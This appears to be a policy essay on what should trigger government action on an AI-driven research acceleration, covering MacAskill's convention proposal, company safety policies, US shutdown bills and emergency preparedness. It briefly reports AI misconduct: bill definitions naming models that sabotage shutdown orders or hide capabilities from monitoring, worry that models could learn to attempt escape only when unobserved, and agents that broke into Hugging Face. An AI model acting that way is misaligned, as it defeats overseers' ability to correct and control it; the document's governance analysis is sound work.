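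## What should trigger action on an AI acceleration, and who should decide?

Even if outsiders had a right to see the companies' internal figures, someone would still have to decide when those figures justify action and what to do. The philosopher William MacAskill has designed a trigger for this. Most of the emergency powers that legislators are drafting are instead meant to stop a single dangerous model.

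### A convention called by experts

MacAskill's trigger is a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI progress had crossed it, using benchmark scores, AI investment and economic statistics as guides. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month from that point and to hold a convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing American models.

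The delegates would draft treaties on about ten subjects that little or no law covers today. These subjects include limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space and the rights of AI systems that might be sentient. The United States would probably have the final say.

The panel should act before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country becomes too strong for the others to bargain with. But it should wait until political leaders can see that an explosion is near and until AI is good enough to help the delegates. MacAskill expects a declaration to make political action easier by turning a gradual change into a definite event. The Somali famine of 2011 gives this some support, since donors had 11 months of warnings but gave most of their money after famine was declared.

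One objection is that the leading country would have little reason to stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would make theft of its models or a pre-emptive attack less likely, and that today's leaders should be uneasy about such an upheaval. He is less convincing on whether the treaties would hold once the United States had far more power than any other country. He suggests it might keep its word anyway, or the treaties could require countries to develop later AI jointly. But states have often ignored the UN Security Council when nobody could make them comply, and a joint project might be the hardest item to agree on.

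MacAskill accepts that his plan works only if the front-runner is more than a month ahead. It also suits only a takeoff that builds up over months or a few years. Ordinary politics could handle a slower one. Delegates would arrive too late for a takeoff lasting days or weeks, but he thinks one that fast is very unlikely, and countries that had agreed in advance could start the pause at once. He finds passing laws on all these subjects now the most compelling alternative, but he prefers a convention because delegates would know more by the time it met, and because planning one should prompt people to start drafting early anyway.

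MacAskill sees no significant downside to having called the convention if the takeoff proves slow. That seems fair for the meeting, but a month's halt at every leading company would be expensive. WHO's Emergency Committee advised three times against declaring an emergency in eastern Congo, although a declaration would have obliged nobody to stop work. Experts who can call a meeting only by also halting an industry will probably wait for more evidence. Setting a lower threshold for the meeting than for the pause would reduce that problem.

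### How much time a threshold leaves

The growth model based on Chan and colleagues' estimates also shows how much time different thresholds would leave. With the average of the historical estimates, the time it takes progress to speed up from s₁ to s₂ times its starting pace is about

19 × (1/s₁ − 1/s₂) months.

| Pace when the trigger is met | Time left until progress is ten times faster than at the start |
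|---|---|
| 1.5 times the starting pace | 10.8 months |
| 2 times | 7.6 months |
| 3 times | 4.4 months |
| 5 times | 1.9 months |

METR took 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's data. If a panel began an 11-week review when the pace had doubled, the pace would be about 2.7 times the starting level by the end. If the panel began when the pace was five times the starting level, it would be about 15 times that level by the end. Even allowing for the model's uncertainty, that is a good reason to call the experts early and give them a deadline.

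### What companies have promised

If-then commitments are triggers that companies set for themselves. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which developers state how they will test their models, which capabilities would worry them, and what safeguards they would add at each threshold.

Several of these policies cover automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the company sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would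 then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's speed test could trigger action too late. In the growth model, progress would pass ten times the starting pace before anyone could confirm that it had run at five times that pace for several months. The test for a superhuman research scientist might give earlier notice, but it requires more judgement.

Some companies have also promised in their policies to tell a government. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US agency when a model needed more than the basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to share information with governments if a model past a threshold posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Companies can drop such promises when they revise their policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the policies they publish, so a written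 promise to notify may bind a company there until it publishes a new version. The law doesn't require developers to promise anything about acceleration.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to providing advance notice. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies should estimate when their models might pass the highest risk level they have defined, so that authorities can plan. The code singles out four risks: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Faster research isn't one of them, so a company could cross its own threshold for automated research without a clear duty to tell any government promptly.

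Governments would also struggle to compare companies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. They want states to have the power to harmonise, check and enforce these commitments, because commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint.

### Powers to stop a model

Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed several ways for the US government to stop a dangerous model.

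| Proposal | Test | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| House shutdown bill | An emergency such as loss of control of a model | The homeland security secretary, consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary | An order to limit or shut down the model |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A model is unsafe | The government, though the company can go to court | The company can't release the model |
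| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, on the government's evidence | The government can block the model |
| SAFE AI Act outline | A serious and immediate danger | The federal government | An order to stop the model |

The House bill is the most developed of the four. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* names the officials who would decide.

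Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists what counts as an incident:

- unintended conduct by a model that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
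- concealment of a capability from monitoring;
- loss of control.

Sabotage and concealment are useful tests because officials could apply them before anyone is hurt. By contrast, the emergency authority in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a separate bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, depends on a "catastrophic risk" such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* also identifies a problem with that bill's reporting rules. If developers must report every time a model escapes from a test environment, they might make the model safer or train it to try escaping only when nobody is watching, and outsiders would see fewer reports in either case.

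None of these tests measures the pace of research. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a power over a model's release, which wouldn't affect a model that a company used only to speed up its own work. The House bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. A developer that kept its best models to itself and sold very little wouldn't be covered.

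The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, differ most in who has to go to court. Under the Senate draft, the government could act first and the company would have to sue, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove its case first. Requiring proof first protects companies against the abuses common with other emergency powers, but it is poorly suited to an acceleration because the government would need evidence that the company holds.

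None of the four is law. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of its draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act outline on 19 November, while the bill's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. A sponsor will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

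The US government has already forced two models offline without a new law. In June 2026 it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The case suggests that officials will act on a warning before any disaster and can reverse the decision within weeks. But the improvised use of export controls affected many more people than the order named, which is part of Frazier's case against using emergency powers before an emergency.

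### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, is probably the body best placed to convene American decision-makers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. That gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

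The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which companies would give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Companies would have to report an acceleration under "other problems". The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so companies that report late face a stern warning from the task force, not a penalty.

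Even so, a standing group that meets regularly and includes the intelligence chief avoids much of the delay in finding the right people. Whether it will act is harder to predict. Clayton has said that the task force will also prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). An official who also has that duty has a reason to want more evidence before raising an alarm, much as WHO officials did when they worried about West Africa's economies.

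### China's framework

China includes AI in its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. China's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

A national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines in September 2025 that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

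However, the guidelines don't solve the problem of acceleration. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes, and they want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities. Monitoring a public chatbot's answers would also reveal little about how fast its developer's research was going. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes closer with its "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, possibly including a meeting, before a model reaches a "red line".

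### Preparing before anyone agrees on the trigger

Governments can prepare without first agreeing on what should trigger action. Mengesha and colleagues asked which government capabilities would help in scenarios from four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They didn't treat acceleration as a separate class, though it could lead to any of the four.

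In their pilot, the team found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries are useful under most decision rules. But they rated mobilising institutions as decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system. A trigger that only convenes people would therefore often help but rarely be enough. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, so lacking one of them could make the whole response fail.

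The team judged that governments couldn't use most of the capabilities in time unless they prepared them first. All these results rest on the same 13 of 65 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice.

Governments can also draft agreements before a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when there is little time to negotiate. Chatham House recommends drafts that settle the scope, main obligations and enforcement in separate parts, which governments can combine to fit the crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough governments were ready to agree.

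The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft can survive a long wait for political support, but no sudden emergency forced that decision. NATO's response to the invasion of Ukraine is better evidence that advance preparation helps in an emergency. Members activated defence plans on the first day because they had already approved them. MacAskill's delegates would have a month to cover about ten subjects. If they arrived with drafts, they could spend that month on the points they disagree on.

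Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that start automatically under set conditions, such as a power to demand data quickly or restrict an AI system for a limited time, subject to court oversight. The threshold for demanding data could be much lower than the threshold for restricting a system, because a needless request does little harm and the data would help officials judge whether a restriction is needed.

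### Rehearsing the decision

Japan's earthquake panel and Uganda's outbreak teams had specific instructions, and the Ugandan teams also had years of practice. The officials who met over Lehman Brothers in 2008 had an unfinished playbook. Nobody has yet used an expert panel to declare an intelligence explosion, and there may be only one real attempt. Officials can't learn the right threshold from a series of false alarms, as weather forecasters can.

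Exercises could replace some of that experience. Chatham House runs scenario exercises for decision-makers, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) called for regular drills as well as set triggers. A more exacting exercise would test the panel itself by giving several groups of experts the same invented companies' figures, one month at a time, and asking after each month whether they would call a meeting or a pause. Some of the companies would be accelerating, and others would only have had a run of good results. The organisers could then measure how late each group acted, count its false alarms, and see whether experts who can call a meeting without a pause act sooner.

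### Where the comparison with other emergencies fails

Unlike an epidemic, an acceleration of research may have no first day, and people disagree about what would count as one. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress accept in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but are less sure how much automation would speed up AI progress. They were responding to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" the technology. Two careful panels could look at the same figures and place the start a year apart. Any threshold will therefore be partly arbitrary, so governments would do better to agree on one in advance than to search for the true start.

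Many outsiders can notice an outbreak, but the best evidence of an AI acceleration is inside the companies whose work a government might stop. In a 2024 scenario by Wasil and colleagues, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times faster and the next makes it ten times faster. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, is already close to the first stage.

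Wasil and colleagues suggested a hotline staffed by specialists, regular government interviews with employees, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Inspectors would probably help most, because they wouldn't depend on an employee deciding to speak up. But bank examiners had full access to Silicon Valley Bank and still acted too slowly, so inspectors would also need a rule about when to report to someone more senior.

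Rivalry is the most serious difference. If one AI developer pauses, its rivals can catch up or overtake it, whereas a town's neighbours gain nothing by staying when it evacuates before a flood. A known threshold could even speed up the race, because a company close to it would have a reason to finish a training run before crossing it. The company would also have a reason to report figures just below the threshold. Depositors in a bank run face a similar problem, since each withdraws for fear that others will. In 2023 the government ended the run by guaranteeing everyone's deposits at once, but no government can give AI developers in every country an equivalent guarantee.

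MacAskill would admit to the convention only countries that verifiably pause, which gives rivals some reason to join. But verification takes time to set up. Inspectors would need to know where the large computing clusters are and be able to tell whether anyone is training models on them. A country that doubted the other side's pause could restart its own training within days. If governments wait for the threshold to build a verification system, most of the month could pass before anyone knows which countries have paused.
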